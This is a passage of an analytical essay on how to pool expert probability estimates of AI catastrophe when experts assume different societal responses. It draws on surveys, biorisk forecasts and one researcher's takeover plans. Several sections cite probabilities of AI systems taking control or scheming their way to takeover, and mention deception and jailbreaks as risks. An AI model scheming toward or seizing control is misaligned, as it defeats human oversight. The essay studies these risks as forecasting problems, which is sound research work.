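Every expert would fill in this table identically. Dietrich and List discuss a requirement called *unanimity preservation*, under which opinions that everyone holds become the group's opinions. Any pooling rule that meets it produces the same table. The 18% is in the bottom row, and the 30% is the share of no-response futures that end in catastrophe, which is 12% divided by 40%. The 24% is the average of the 18%, a number in the table, and the 30%, a ratio of two others.

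The theorem that best supports simple averaging also assumes that everyone is answering the same question. Under *eventwise independence*, the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List explain that weighted averages are the only rules that satisfy this requirement and unanimity preservation, provided there are more than two possible worlds. The theorem doesn't cover averaging in a mixed survey, where half the numbers are probabilities of catastrophe and half are probabilities of catastrophe given no response from society.

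The main theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds has the same problem. The argument is that this method satisfies *external Bayesianity*, which Elkin and Pettigrew describe in *Opinion Pooling* as the requirement that when a group learns something, the result should be the same whether the members update their opinions before pooling them or pool first and then update. But the definition has every member update on the same information, and in the survey only half the experts answered as if they had learned that no response will come.

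Mixing questions can also lead a group to a decision that every member opposes. Suppose a government will pay for an expensive emergency plan only if the all-things-considered risk is above 20%. Each expert puts that risk at 18% and would advise against the plan, but the average of their answers is 24%, so the government pays for it. Averaging is supposed to prevent this. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem by Philippe Mongin, which implies that, among rules that return a single probability, only weighted averages guarantee that a group with shared values never reverses a unanimous preference. The guarantee fails here because the government averaged answers to two different questions.

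Giving some experts more weight than others doesn't solve the problem either. In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) tested weights based on signs of good judgment, such as the quality of people's reasoning and their openness to changing their minds. Most of their methods did better than the simple average and the median, though most were also very similar to one another. But in one of their three datasets, experts predicted whether repeating a study would give a statistically significant result in the same direction, a question that leaves little room for different readings. In a mixed survey, weights only replace *s* with a weighted share. The average reaches 18% only if everyone who assumed business as usual gets a weight of zero, and careful reasoners are not necessarily the ones who gave all-things-considered estimates.

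A pooled opinion could also be an interval instead of a single number, which Elkin and Pettigrew discuss under the name of imprecise probabilities. The interval from 18% to 30% contains both correct answers, but readers would probably conclude, wrongly, that these experts are uncertain or disagree about the risk.

The theory of pooling deals with a later stage of the work, so none of this is a criticism of it. Elkin and Pettigrew admit that their working assumptions, including the shared agenda, "fail more often than they hold" outside textbooks. They review methods for pooling experts who have opinions about different propositions, but an analyst using those methods still has to know which proposition each number belongs to. In *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010) set out a procedure for expert surveys in which designing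 the questions is the fourth step and pooling is an optional part of the seventh and last. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* likewise lists a well-defined question among the steps that every method requires. If a survey collected *a*, *b* and *q* separately, an analyst could pool those and calculate *u* from them. Dietrich and List (2017) propose a similar approach in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, pooling basic judgments first and letting them constrain the rest.

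### Is a mixed average a fair hedge?

Someone might accept all of this and still defend the 24%. Nobody knows whether society will respond, and AI experts are not necessarily experts on politics, so their 60% may be badly wrong. On this view, averaging in the business-as-usual answers is a sensible compromise because they allow for the possibility that no response comes.

To test the defence, let *r* be the response probability that a well-informed forecaster would give. The correct all-things-considered estimate is then *a* − *r*(*a* − *b*), and the mixed average equals it only if (1 − *s*)*q* = *r*, which means

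*s* = 1 − *r*/*q*

For the average to be correct, the share of experts who assume business as usual, *s*, must equal the proportion by which the experts as a group overestimate the chance of a response, *r*. If they say 60% and the right figure is 30%, *s* must be one half. If the right figure is 45%, *s* must be one quarter. If their estimate is right, *s* must be zero. But *s* depends on the questionnaire's wording and how people read it, while *r* depends on politics, and I see no mechanism that would make *s* match the overestimate.

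The compromise also can help only when the experts overestimate the chance of a response. If they underestimate it, the formula makes *s* negative, which is impossible, and any mixing makes the estimate worse. This case matters because sleepwalk bias, if it affects these experts, would make their *q* too low.

Complete ignorance about *q* leads to a risk of 20%, not 24%. A person who considers every value of *q* from 0% to 100% equally likely should use the average value, 50%, because *u* changes linearly with *q*. A risk of 24% would require an average *q* of 30%, which is a definite opinion about politics and needs its own argument.

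Averaging is the right way to combine estimates that assume different, mutually exclusive futures, as long as the weights are the probabilities of those futures. If 40% of the experts had assumed no response and written 30%, and 60% had assumed a response and written 10%, the mean would be 18%. The hedge probably appeals to people because it resembles this calculation. But in the mixed survey, half the experts assumed business as usual and wrote 30%, while the other half wrote 18%, which already includes a 40% chance of no response. Averaging the two equally raises the total weight on no-response futures to 70%: 50% from the first group and 20% from the second.

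A more modest defence concerns uncertainty about the reader instead of society. Suppose you must publish one number, and half your readers want the business-as-usual estimate while half want the all-things-considered one. Publishing 24% leaves everyone 6 points off, whereas publishing 18% or 30% leaves half of them 12 points off. If large errors do disproportionate harm, 24% is the better choice. If harm grows with the square of the error, the mixed average is the best compromise only when *s* equals the share of readers who want the business-as-usual estimate. Even then, publishing both numbers with labels would give every reader the estimate they want.

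## Experts who gave estimates with and without a response

Asking the same people for estimates with and without a response avoids most of the problems of comparing separate surveys. Dividing an expert's with-response estimate by their business-as-usual estimate gives *b*/*a*, the share of the risk that would remain with the response. The expert in the earlier example puts the risk at 30% without a response and 10% with one, so that share is one third.

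The ratio also limits the response discount. Because *D* = *q*(1 − *b*/*a*), an expert with a ratio of one third has a discount of at most two thirds, even if they are certain the response will come.

### The MIT panel

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts finished all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

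For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable in one of eight other areas, such as a global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. A risk that cost more than $100 billion but killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic, so the category is far broader than extinction.

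The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments "continue their existing practices" and add no further measures against AI risk. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The first scenario closely matches the definition of *a*, and the estimates for the second give *b* for a loosely specified response.

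Saeri and colleagues report most of the figures below. The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from a trade press article, PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026). That article misreports the panel's most common top concern, so those two figures are less reliable. The 17% for misalignment is calculated from a reported fall of 8 points to 9%.

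| Risk | Business as usual (*a*) | Pragmatic mitigations (*b*) | *b*/*a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 0.42 |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 0.53 |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 0.55 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 0.56 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 0.57 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 0.61 |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 0.71 |

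"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities, such as deception or cyber-offence, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems.

The experts thought that pragmatic efforts would reduce most of these risks by a little under half. Each ratio divides the estimate with pragmatic efforts by the estimate under business as usual. Rounding could change a ratio by up to about 0.05, so the differences between the middle rows aren't meaningful. Sampling error is even larger. For example, the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks under business as usual runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. Six of the 24 risks were below 10% under business as usual, and none were below 5% with pragmatic efforts, so the ratio for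 each of those six must be more than one half.

The biggest falls in percentage points were for risks that started high. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons, which their design can't separate: experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or a high number may simply have more room to fall. Using a ratio instead of a difference deals with most of the third. Room to fall can't be the whole explanation, because misalignment and environmental harm both start at about 17%, but one falls by 8 points and the other by 5. The definitions count work already under way as business as usual, so if experts credited it to the mitigation scenario instead, their *a* is too high and their ratio too low.

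The ratio for competitive dynamics may be low partly because the risk and the response overlap. The risk is that developers and states will neglect safety to win a race, and the response scenario has them making an effort on safety, so assuming the response rules out some of the risk. "Governance failure", another of the 24 risks, has the same problem, because experts had to estimate how badly governments will manage AI while assuming that they make sensible efforts to manage it.

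These are also ratios of panel averages, which can differ a lot from the typical expert's own ratio because the people with the highest estimates dominate the averages. If one expert's estimate falls from 40% to 20% and another's is 2% in both scenarios, the averages are 21% and 11%, a ratio of 0.52. But the experts' own ratios are 0.5 and 1, which average 0.75. Saeri and colleagues have put their data online, so somebody could calculate each expert's ratio and see how much the ratios vary.

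Asking one person both questions can bias the answers. Some experts may have given lower numbers for "pragmatic mitigations" than for "business as usual" partly because the labels suggested they should. Others may have stayed too close to their first answer. Expected severity fell by a statistically significant amount for all 24 risks, but that would happen whether experts believed in the mitigations or followed the labels. Showing each scenario to a different, randomly chosen half of the panel would help separate these effects from real belief in the mitigations, though it would require more experts.

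### What the experts imagined by "pragmatic mitigations"

Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the response short because they worried that specifying a figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would fix experts' attention on a number whose practical meaning was unclear. In a pilot with six experts, participants took the description to mean realistic near-term measures, as intended. But Saeri and colleagues accept that experts "may have imagined different policy packages", which would add noise to the comparison.

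The experts' written reasons show some of these packages. One person who rated discrimination listed bias audits, more diverse training data, human oversight and basic compliance with regulation. Another, considering toxic content, had in mind better safety filters, labels on synthetic media and pressure from advertisers. Different risks call for different measures, but experts rating the same risk could also have pictured different responses, such as a voluntary code or a strict licensing system.

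Differences in the measures experts imagine may do more than add noise to the pooled estimate. Suppose every expert puts a risk at 20% under business as usual, but half imagine weak measures that reduce it to 16% and half imagine strong measures that reduce it to 8%. The average with mitigations is 12%, which is 0.6 times the business-as-usual estimate, although the ratio is 0.8 for the weak measures and 0.4 for the strong ones. A larger panel would estimate the 0.6 more precisely without telling a government which measures would achieve it.

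A vague response also makes it hard to keep *b* separate from *q*. The expert on discrimination gave severe harm, the level below catastrophe, a 30% chance under business as usual and a 20% chance with mitigations. The expert went no lower partly because the measures might be "unevenly applied, insufficiently enforced, or circumvented by competitive pressures". That could reasonably count as a weakness of the response, which belongs in *b*, or as a chance that the response never properly happens, which belongs in *q*. The panel did not estimate *q* for any of the risks, so its answers are not enough to calculate an all-things-considered estimate.

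### Comparison with forecasting tournaments

The panel's probabilities are far above the 0.01–0.35% by 2030 that Saeri and colleagues report from forecasting tournaments. They say the comparison is difficult because their definition of catastrophe was more lenient, requiring a million deaths where the tournament required about 800 million. The financial threshold probably matters at least as much, because cyberattacks could cost the world $100 billion without causing anything that a tournament forecaster would count as a catastrophe.

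The response assumption explains very little of this gap. The panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 61 times the highest tournament figure, and its 12% under pragmatic mitigations is still 34 times that figure. The tournament forecasters were probably giving all-things-considered estimates, but even if they had been certain that pragmatic mitigations were coming, this would account for a factor of less than two. The rest must come from how the event was defined and who was answering. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are not proven forecasters, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

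They also describe their results as broadly consistent, within a factor of ten, with estimates from forecasting platforms, and cite a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Agreement that loose can't show whether two groups made the same assumption about society, because that assumption changes the estimates here by a factor of about two.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It covers the ninth wave of a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which experts estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% by 2050, and no more than about one in four by 2031. LEAP's damage threshold is the same as the MIT panel's and its death threshold is 20,000 times lower, yet the MIT panel gave a similar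 probability to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone. The MIT definition is broader in other ways, since it includes harms to democracy and privacy and doesn't require a single event, but the MIT experts may also be more worried.

### Biological risk with named safeguards

The ratio is easier to interpret when the response is defined more precisely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that, in 2028, humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under various assumptions about large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots.

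| What the experts assumed | Median annual risk |
|---|---|
| No stated condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same ability, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard would have AI companies keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety rules. The other would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. The ratio between the last two rows is 0.4/1.25, or 0.32. The more quotable 1.5% assumes a different AI ability, so dividing 0.4% by it would be a mistake.

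The ratio of 0.32 covers the whole risk of a human-caused epidemic, some of which has nothing to do with AI. The AI ability added 0.95 percentage points to the 0.3% baseline, and only 0.1 of those points remained with the safeguards, so the ratio for the added risk seems closer to 0.11. That is probably too low, because screening orders of synthetic DNA would also stop some attackers who never use AI, which should bring the non-AI risk below 0.3%. If it fell to 0.2%, AI would account for half of the remaining 0.4%, and the ratio for the added risk would be 0.21. Subtracting medians is also a rough method, since the median expert may differ from row to row.

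The 1.25% may not be a pure business-as-usual estimate either. Experts who imagined AI giving half of non-experts this ability might well have expected governments or companies to respond. For example, if they allowed for a 30% chance of these two safeguards, their estimate of the risk without safeguards would have been about 1.6%, because 0.7 × 1.61% + 0.3 × 0.4% = 1.25%. The ratio would then be 0.25 instead of 0.32.

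Most of the experts expected AI to reach the abilities in question between 2030 and 2040, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Anyone who accepts the experts' conditional forecasts should therefore put the baseline risk well above 0.3%. This finding is about the technology, so it should raise the estimates both with and without safeguards.

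New evidence can lower both estimates too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of a randomised trial of whether LLMs help people with laboratory work. Their forecasts also moved closer together. Comparing a forecast someone made before seeing the results with one they made afterwards that assumed safeguards would wrongly credit this fall to the safeguards.

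### Takeover risk at five levels of political will

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how likely AI systems are to take control from humans, given different responses to that danger. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five scenarios with progressively less political will to prevent a takeover. His estimates of the risk run from 7% in the best scenario to 75% in the worst. Charbel Raphael, who commented on the post and disputes parts of it, gives the full list in a table with a probability for each scenario.

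| Plan | What it assumes | Probability | Takeover risk | Ratio to Plan D | Ratio to Plan E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work | 5% | 7% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| B | The US government secures one to three years | 10% | 13% | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| C | The leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety | 25% | 20% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
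| D | A small team inside the company, with little computing power | 45% | 45% | 1 | 0.60 |
| E | Almost no dedicated effort | 15% | 75% | 1.67 | 1 |

Multiplying each risk by its probability and adding the results gives 38.15%, though the two decimal places are not meaningful. This is the formula for *u* with five outcomes instead of two. The result is Greenblatt's all-things-considered estimate if the probabilities are his own; otherwise, it combines his view of the danger with someone else's view of politics.

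The ratios, and any claim about how much society's response matters, depend on which plan counts as business as usual. The choice is not obvious. Present practices include some safety work, so Plan D is a better match than Plan E, the plan with the highest risk. Plan E suits someone who thinks of business as usual as doing nothing, while someone who thinks the leading company already takes the danger seriously might choose Plan C. With Plan E as the baseline, the average risk of 38.15% implies a response discount of 49%. With Plan D, the discount is only 15%, because the average then includes a 15% chance that society does *less* than business as usual. Leaving out Plan E and rescaling the other probabilities lowers the average to 31.6% and raises the discount to 30%.

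Plans D and E, the bad scenarios, contribute 31.5 of the 38.15 points in the average. Plan A contributes about a third of a point because it is unlikely and comparatively safe. Doubling the takeover risk under Plan A, the most ambitious response on the list, would add only about a third of a point to the total, but it would double the ratio for that plan.

Charbel Raphael objects to the 13% for Plan B because he doubts that the United States could spend one to three years on safety while Chinese companies kept working. He asked the AI model Claude for a better number, and it suggested about 27%, which isn't an expert estimate. Using 27% for Plan B alone raises the total by only 1.4 points, to 39.55%, but it raises the ratio of Plan B to Plan D from 0.29 to 0.60. Two people could therefore have nearly the same all-things-considered estimate and disagree by a factor of two about how much of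 the risk a national effort would leave.

The plans also differ in more than the response. A company can use a nine-month lead for safety work only if it has one, which depends on its competitors as well as on political will. Some of the difference between Plans C and D may therefore come from the circumstances that make each plan possible, so it is unclear whether these ratios show causal effects at all.

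### A response forecast without a matching risk forecast

The same wave of LEAP that covered smaller AI disasters, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, also included questions about a global catastrophe and a government response. A global catastrophe meant the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts forecast the chance of AI directly causing one in two scenarios. In the first, AI progress up to 2030 is slow and leaves AI as a capable assistant. In the second, progress is rapid and produces AI that can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

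| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Dividing one row by the other gives 0.2 for both 2050 and 2100, but this ratio doesn't estimate *b*/*a*, because the rows differ in how fast the technology develops and neither specifies how society responds. Forecasters explained that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Their forecasts evidently allow for a response, so both rows look like all-things-considered estimates.

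In a separate question, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. Such a well-specified *q* is rare. But the Forecasting Research Institute does not report how likely experts thought a catastrophe would be with or without such a restriction.

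Without that link, the ratio could be almost anything. With a response probability of 50%, *u* is halfway between *a* and *b*. If *u* is the 5% risk by 2050 under rapid progress, *a* and *b* must add up to 10%. They could be 5.5% and 4.5%, a ratio of 0.82, or 9% and 1%, a ratio of 0.11. Even this calculation assumes too much, because the 50% isn't conditional on rapid progress, and experts who expected rapid progress might think a restriction more likely. Asking the same experts two more questions would have settled the ratio.

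The restriction question is also narrow enough to exclude other responses. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting a release because the models were already out. Some forecasters who expected a restriction to come late argued that companies would hold models back voluntarily, which wouldn't count either. The chance of *some* response is therefore higher than the chance of this one, so using the 50% for responses in general would understate *q*.

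### How far the ratio varies

The kind of response seems to matter more than the kind of risk. Estimates for the seven MIT risks all used one description of the response, and the ratio ranges from 0.42 to 0.71. For Greenblatt's single risk, with Plan D as the baseline, it ranges from 0.16 for a decade of international cooperation to 0.44 for one company's efforts. A 20% risk under business as usual would fall to about 14% at the highest of these ratios and about 3% at the lowest. Modest efforts leave roughly half of the risk in most of the estimates, and ambitious ones leave much less. However, this pattern depends on comparing a panel's five-year estimates of very broad harms with one researcher's estimates of AI takeover.

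The biological study fits the pattern loosely. Its two safeguards are less ambitious than an international agreement to slow AI down, but they block particular steps an attacker would have to take. Its ratio of 0.32 is lower than any in the MIT table. A response aimed at a known weak point may reduce risk more than a general effort against a danger nobody fully understands. One expert on the MIT panel made a similar point about misalignment, writing that "we have no unified theory" for understanding how AI systems develop goals of their own or for preventing it.

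There is much less evidence on how the ratio varies between experts who consider the same risk and the same response. The MIT and biological studies report averages and medians for whole groups, and Greenblatt's estimates come from one person. Charbel Raphael roughly estimates a 20% chance that AI systems scheme their way to a takeover, and 10% after mitigations. That seems to be a ratio of one half, but he wasn't considering any of Greenblatt's plans. The ratio could easily vary more between individual experts than between the risks in the MIT table. Some members of that panel thought pragmatic measures would reduce misalignment risk only slightly, while the panel's averages imply that these measures would remove nearly half of it.

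## Converting estimates to a common baseline

Few experts publish estimates both with and without a response. Most give one number, so an analyst who wants to pool their figures has to convert some of them using judgments borrowed from other people. The aim is a *common baseline*, a single response assumption that every estimate shares before pooling. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the target. Decide whether the pooled number should be a business-as-usual estimate or an all-things-considered one, and settle the event and the deadline.
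2. Classify each estimate as *a*, *b*, *u* or unknown, using the wording of the question and the expert's written reasons.
3. Convert the estimates that don't match the target, and leave alone those that do.
4. Pool the results.
5. Report how far the pooled number moves under other plausible conversions.

The right target depends on how the estimate will be used. A government that wants to know how likely it is to face a catastrophe needs *u*. If it is deciding whether to fund a response, it needs *a* and *b*, because the difference between them is how much the response would reduce the risk. The all-things-considered estimate is a poor guide to that decision because it already accounts for the chance that the government will fund the response.

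The response discount converts between the two possible targets:

*u* = *a*(1 − *D*)

*a* = *u*/(1 − *D*)

In both conversions, the discount is *D* = *q*(1 − *b*/*a*). With the 40% discount from the running example, 30% becomes 30% × 0.6 = 18%, and 18% converts back to 18%/0.6 = 30%. To convert a with-response estimate to *u*, we first divide it by *b*/*a* to get *a*, then apply the discount.

These conversions are exact if *D* comes from the same expert as the estimate, but rough if the analyst takes it from elsewhere. If that discount could be anything from 6% to 56%, a business-as-usual estimate of 20% converts to an all-things-considered estimate of 9% to 19%, while an all-things-considered estimate of 20% converts to a business-as-usual estimate of 21% to 45%. The top of each range is about 2.1 times the bottom, but the second range is more than twice as wide in percentage points, so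 *u* is usually the safer target when either would do.

### What Ord's factor of two leaves open

Ord's totals of 1 in 3 and 1 in 6 imply a 50% discount, which many pairs of *q* and *b*/*a* would produce:

| Response probability (*q*) | Share of risk remaining (*b*/*a*) | Total risk if the response comes (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.17 | 5.6% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 11.1% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 16.7% |

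The two figures establish only that *q* is at least 50% and *b*/*a* is at most one half. That is enough to convert one of Ord's totals into the other, but not to decide whether to campaign for the response. In the first row, guaranteeing the response would eliminate the risk. In the last row, the response is coming anyway, so campaigning for it would achieve nothing.

Ord's revolver metaphor narrows the possibilities slightly. The risk is 1 in 3 with two bullets left, 1 in 6 with one, and zero with none. For the average risk to be 1 in 6, the average number of bullets left must be one, so the chance of removing neither must equal the chance of removing both. Ord's view that humanity will probably remove one bullet would fit chances of 10% for neither, 80% for one and 10% for both, or chances of 20%, 60% and 20%. If removing any bullet counts as a response, the first set gives *q* = 90% and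 *b*/*a* = 0.44, and the second gives *q* = 80% and *b*/*a* = 0.38. Ord offered the revolver only as a metaphor, so it probably doesn't justify much more calculation than this.

### Five estimates, one of them unclassifiable

Suppose an analyst wants an all-things-considered estimate from five experts who considered the same event and deadline. Only the first gave a full set of figures: a 40% risk without a response, a 20% risk with one, and a 50% chance of a response. For the others, the analyst assumes that *q* is between 20% and 80% and *b*/*a* is between 0.3 and 0.7, with central values of 50% and 0.5. This gives a central discount of 25%, with a range of 6% to 56%. The range for *b*/*a* roughly follows the measured ratios for modest efforts and specific safeguards. The range for *q* is mostly a guess, and it is wide because politics is hard to predict.

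| Expert | Published figure | Assumption | Converted to *u* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | No further response | 30% | Exact |
| 2 | 20% | No further response | 15% | 8.8–18.8% |
| 3 | 10% | All things considered | 10% | Exact |
| 4 | 6% | The response comes | 9% | 6.5–17.2% |
| 5 | 24% | Not stated | 24% or 18% | 10.6–24% |

Expert 4's figure rises because the analyst has to add back the futures in which society does not respond. Dividing 6% by 0.5 gives a business-as-usual estimate of 12%, and the 25% discount then reduces it to 9%.

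Nobody can tell what Expert 5 assumed. If the 24% is already an all-things-considered estimate, it needs no conversion and the mean of the five is 17.6%. If it is a business-as-usual estimate, it becomes 18% and the mean is 16.4%. Leaving Expert 5 out gives 16%. The conversions matter more here than this classification, because the mean is 13% with every range at its lowest and 20% with every range at its highest. A fair summary is "about 17%, with a range of 13% to 20% from the conversions alone". That range doesn't include the experts' uncertainty about AI itself.

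The plain average of the published figures is 20%, at the top of this range. Conversion lowers the central figure by about three percentage points, which is less than the width of the range. An analyst could replace the range with a single figure by getting a reply from Expert 5 and the missing figures from Experts 2 and 4.

### Choosing a conversion method

The most cautious method is to pool each class separately, without converting, and publish the results side by side. Saeri and colleagues in effect did this for AI with their two scenarios, and it works well for them because the same people answered for both. Among the five experts above, the two business-as-usual estimates average 30%, and the one all-things-considered estimate is 10%. Much of that gap exists because Expert 1 is more worried than Expert 3, so it does not show a discount of 67%.

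Scaling probabilities by a common discount, as in the example, gives every expert an estimate for the same target, but some of those estimates can be impossible. With a discount of 40%, an all-things-considered estimate of 70% becomes a business-as-usual estimate of 117%. Since *a* can't exceed 100%, an expert who puts *u* at 70% can't have a discount above 30%, so the borrowed discount of 40% must be wrong for that expert.

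Scaling the odds avoids this problem because no factor can push a probability above 100%. In the running example, going from 18% to 30% multiplies the odds by 1.95. The same factor turns 70% into 82% and 1% into 1.9%, whereas reversing the 40% discount gives 117% and 1.7%. However, scaling odds assumes that the discount shrinks as the risk grows, which seems reasonable for people who expect disaster whatever society does. Scaling odds also removes the warning that an impossible answer such as 117% provides.

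Both methods treat the discount as a single known value. An analyst can instead assign probability distributions to *q* and *b*/*a*, draw many pairs of values and convert the estimate with each pair. If *q* and *b*/*a* are independent and every value in the example's ranges is equally likely, an all-things-considered estimate of 18% converts to business-as-usual estimates that average 24.5% and range from 19% to 41%. Converting with the average discount would give 24%. The average of the converted estimates is half a point higher because dividing by 1 − *D* raises the result more when *D* is above its average than it lowers the result when *D* is equally far below. The main benefit of the method is the range, which is only as reliable as the chosen distributions.

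Another approach adjusts mixed estimates, which often contradict one another, to make them consistent. *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006), by Osherson and Vardi, addresses panels whose combined probabilities can't all be right. As Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues explain in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, the solution is to find the set of probabilities that obeys the rules of probability and has the smallest sum of squared differences from the panel's answers. Experts can skip questions, but if they are all consistent and answer everything, the method gives the ordinary average. In several experiments by Osherson and Vardi, it made panel members' forecasts more accurate.

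The calculation is very slow for large panels, and much of the work by Predd and colleagues is about speeding it up. It is easy with only two events, a response and a catastrophe. Suppose a panel gives a 12% chance that society doesn't respond and a catastrophe happens, and a 6% chance that society responds and a catastrophe still happens. A separate survey puts the chance of any catastrophe at 24%. The panel's two figures should add up to the survey's, but they total 18%, which is 6 points too low. The nearest consistent set moves each of the three figures by 2 points, to 14%, 8% and 22%.

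That would be sensible if each figure contained random error. But if the 24% is a mixed average, as in the survey of identical experts, the first two figures were already right and the method has made both worse. Predd and colleagues note that the solution is the most likely one if the panel's answers are correct probabilities plus random noise, but the error isn't random when an expert answers a different question.

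Pooling is harder if experts gave probabilities for different things and nobody can convert them. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, notes that there are far fewer proposals for such cases than for ordinary pooling, and argues against four of them.

*Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner and colleagues, 2009) describes a method from medicine that handles known differences between questions more directly. It compares each study with an idealised study of the target question, and assessors judge how far each flaw or mismatch is likely to have shifted the result. The analyst corrects the result and widens its uncertainty to reflect the assessors' doubts before pooling it with the others. For AI estimates, a different assumption about society's response would be one such mismatch, and a different definition of catastrophe could be another.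 The approach is attractive because it would give less weight to heavily converted estimates. But it relies on the standard errors that medical studies report, and an expert who writes "20%" usually doesn't provide one.

Of these methods, only separate pooling has a clear example among AI estimates. Scaling and distributions require only arithmetic and a defensible discount, so in principle anyone could apply them to the published figures. The consistency method and bias adjustment could also be used in principle, but they come from work on expert panels in general and on medical evidence. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) applies a consistency method to expert forecasts and to the beliefs of language models, which is a different task from pooling experts' estimates of AI risk.

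### Why the order of pooling matters

If a survey collects *a*, *b* and *q* from everyone, an analyst can calculate each expert's *u* and average the results, or average the three components and calculate *u* once. These sound equivalent, but they give different answers:

| | *a* | *b* | *q* | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 60% | 50% | 20% | 58% |
| Second expert | 20% | 2% | 90% | 3.8% |
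| Average of the column | 40% | 26% | 55% | 30.9% |
| *u* calculated from the averaged components | | | | 32.3% |

The reason is that *u* contains a product. Since *u* = *a* − *q*(*a* − *b*), the average of the experts' estimates depends on the average of *q*(*a* − *b*), which is not the average of *q* times the average of *a* − *b*. The two differ by the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together across experts:

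mean of *u* = (*u* from averaged components) − cov(*q*, *a* − *b*)

The two experts' values of *q* are 35 points below and above the average of 55%, and their values of *a* − *b* are 4 points below and above the average of 14 points. The covariance is 0.35 × 4, or 1.4 points, which is the gap between 32.3% and 30.9%. It is positive because the expert who thinks a response more likely also thinks it would remove more risk. If that expert instead thought it would remove less risk than the other expert did, averaging the components first would give the lower answer.

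A gap of 1.4 points is small compared with the disagreement between these two experts. Averaging their discounts produces a much larger gap. The discounts are 3.3% and 81%, which average 42.2%. Applying that to the average business-as-usual estimate of 40% gives 23.1%, which is nearly 8 points too low because the second expert's large discount removes risk that only the first expert believes in. Anyone who applies an average discount from one survey to the average estimate from another could make the same mistake, and can't check the size of the error without individual answers.

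The better default is to combine each expert's figures first, because each *u* is then one expert's actual opinion. Averaging the components makes sense if different people are the best judges of each one, such as political scientists for *q* and engineers for *b*. It is risky if many people skipped questions. *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* warns that simple averaging requires everyone to be consistent and to answer every question. In Predd and colleagues' example, three people each skip one question and are perfectly consistent on the other two, but the averages put the chance that two events both happen at 20% and the chance of one of those events at 10%, which is impossible.

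The group's business-as-usual estimate depends on how the analyst averages. The simple average of *a* in the table is 40%. The analyst could instead average the experts' probabilities for each of the four combinations of response and catastrophe, then look only at futures without a response. The first expert gave those futures an 80% chance and the second gave them 10%, so the first expert's *a* counts eight times as much, and the group's *a* becomes 55.6%. That weighting would be right if correctly predicting the absence of a response showed that the first expert was also the better judge of AI. It probably shows only a better grasp of politics, so 40% seems the better common baseline.

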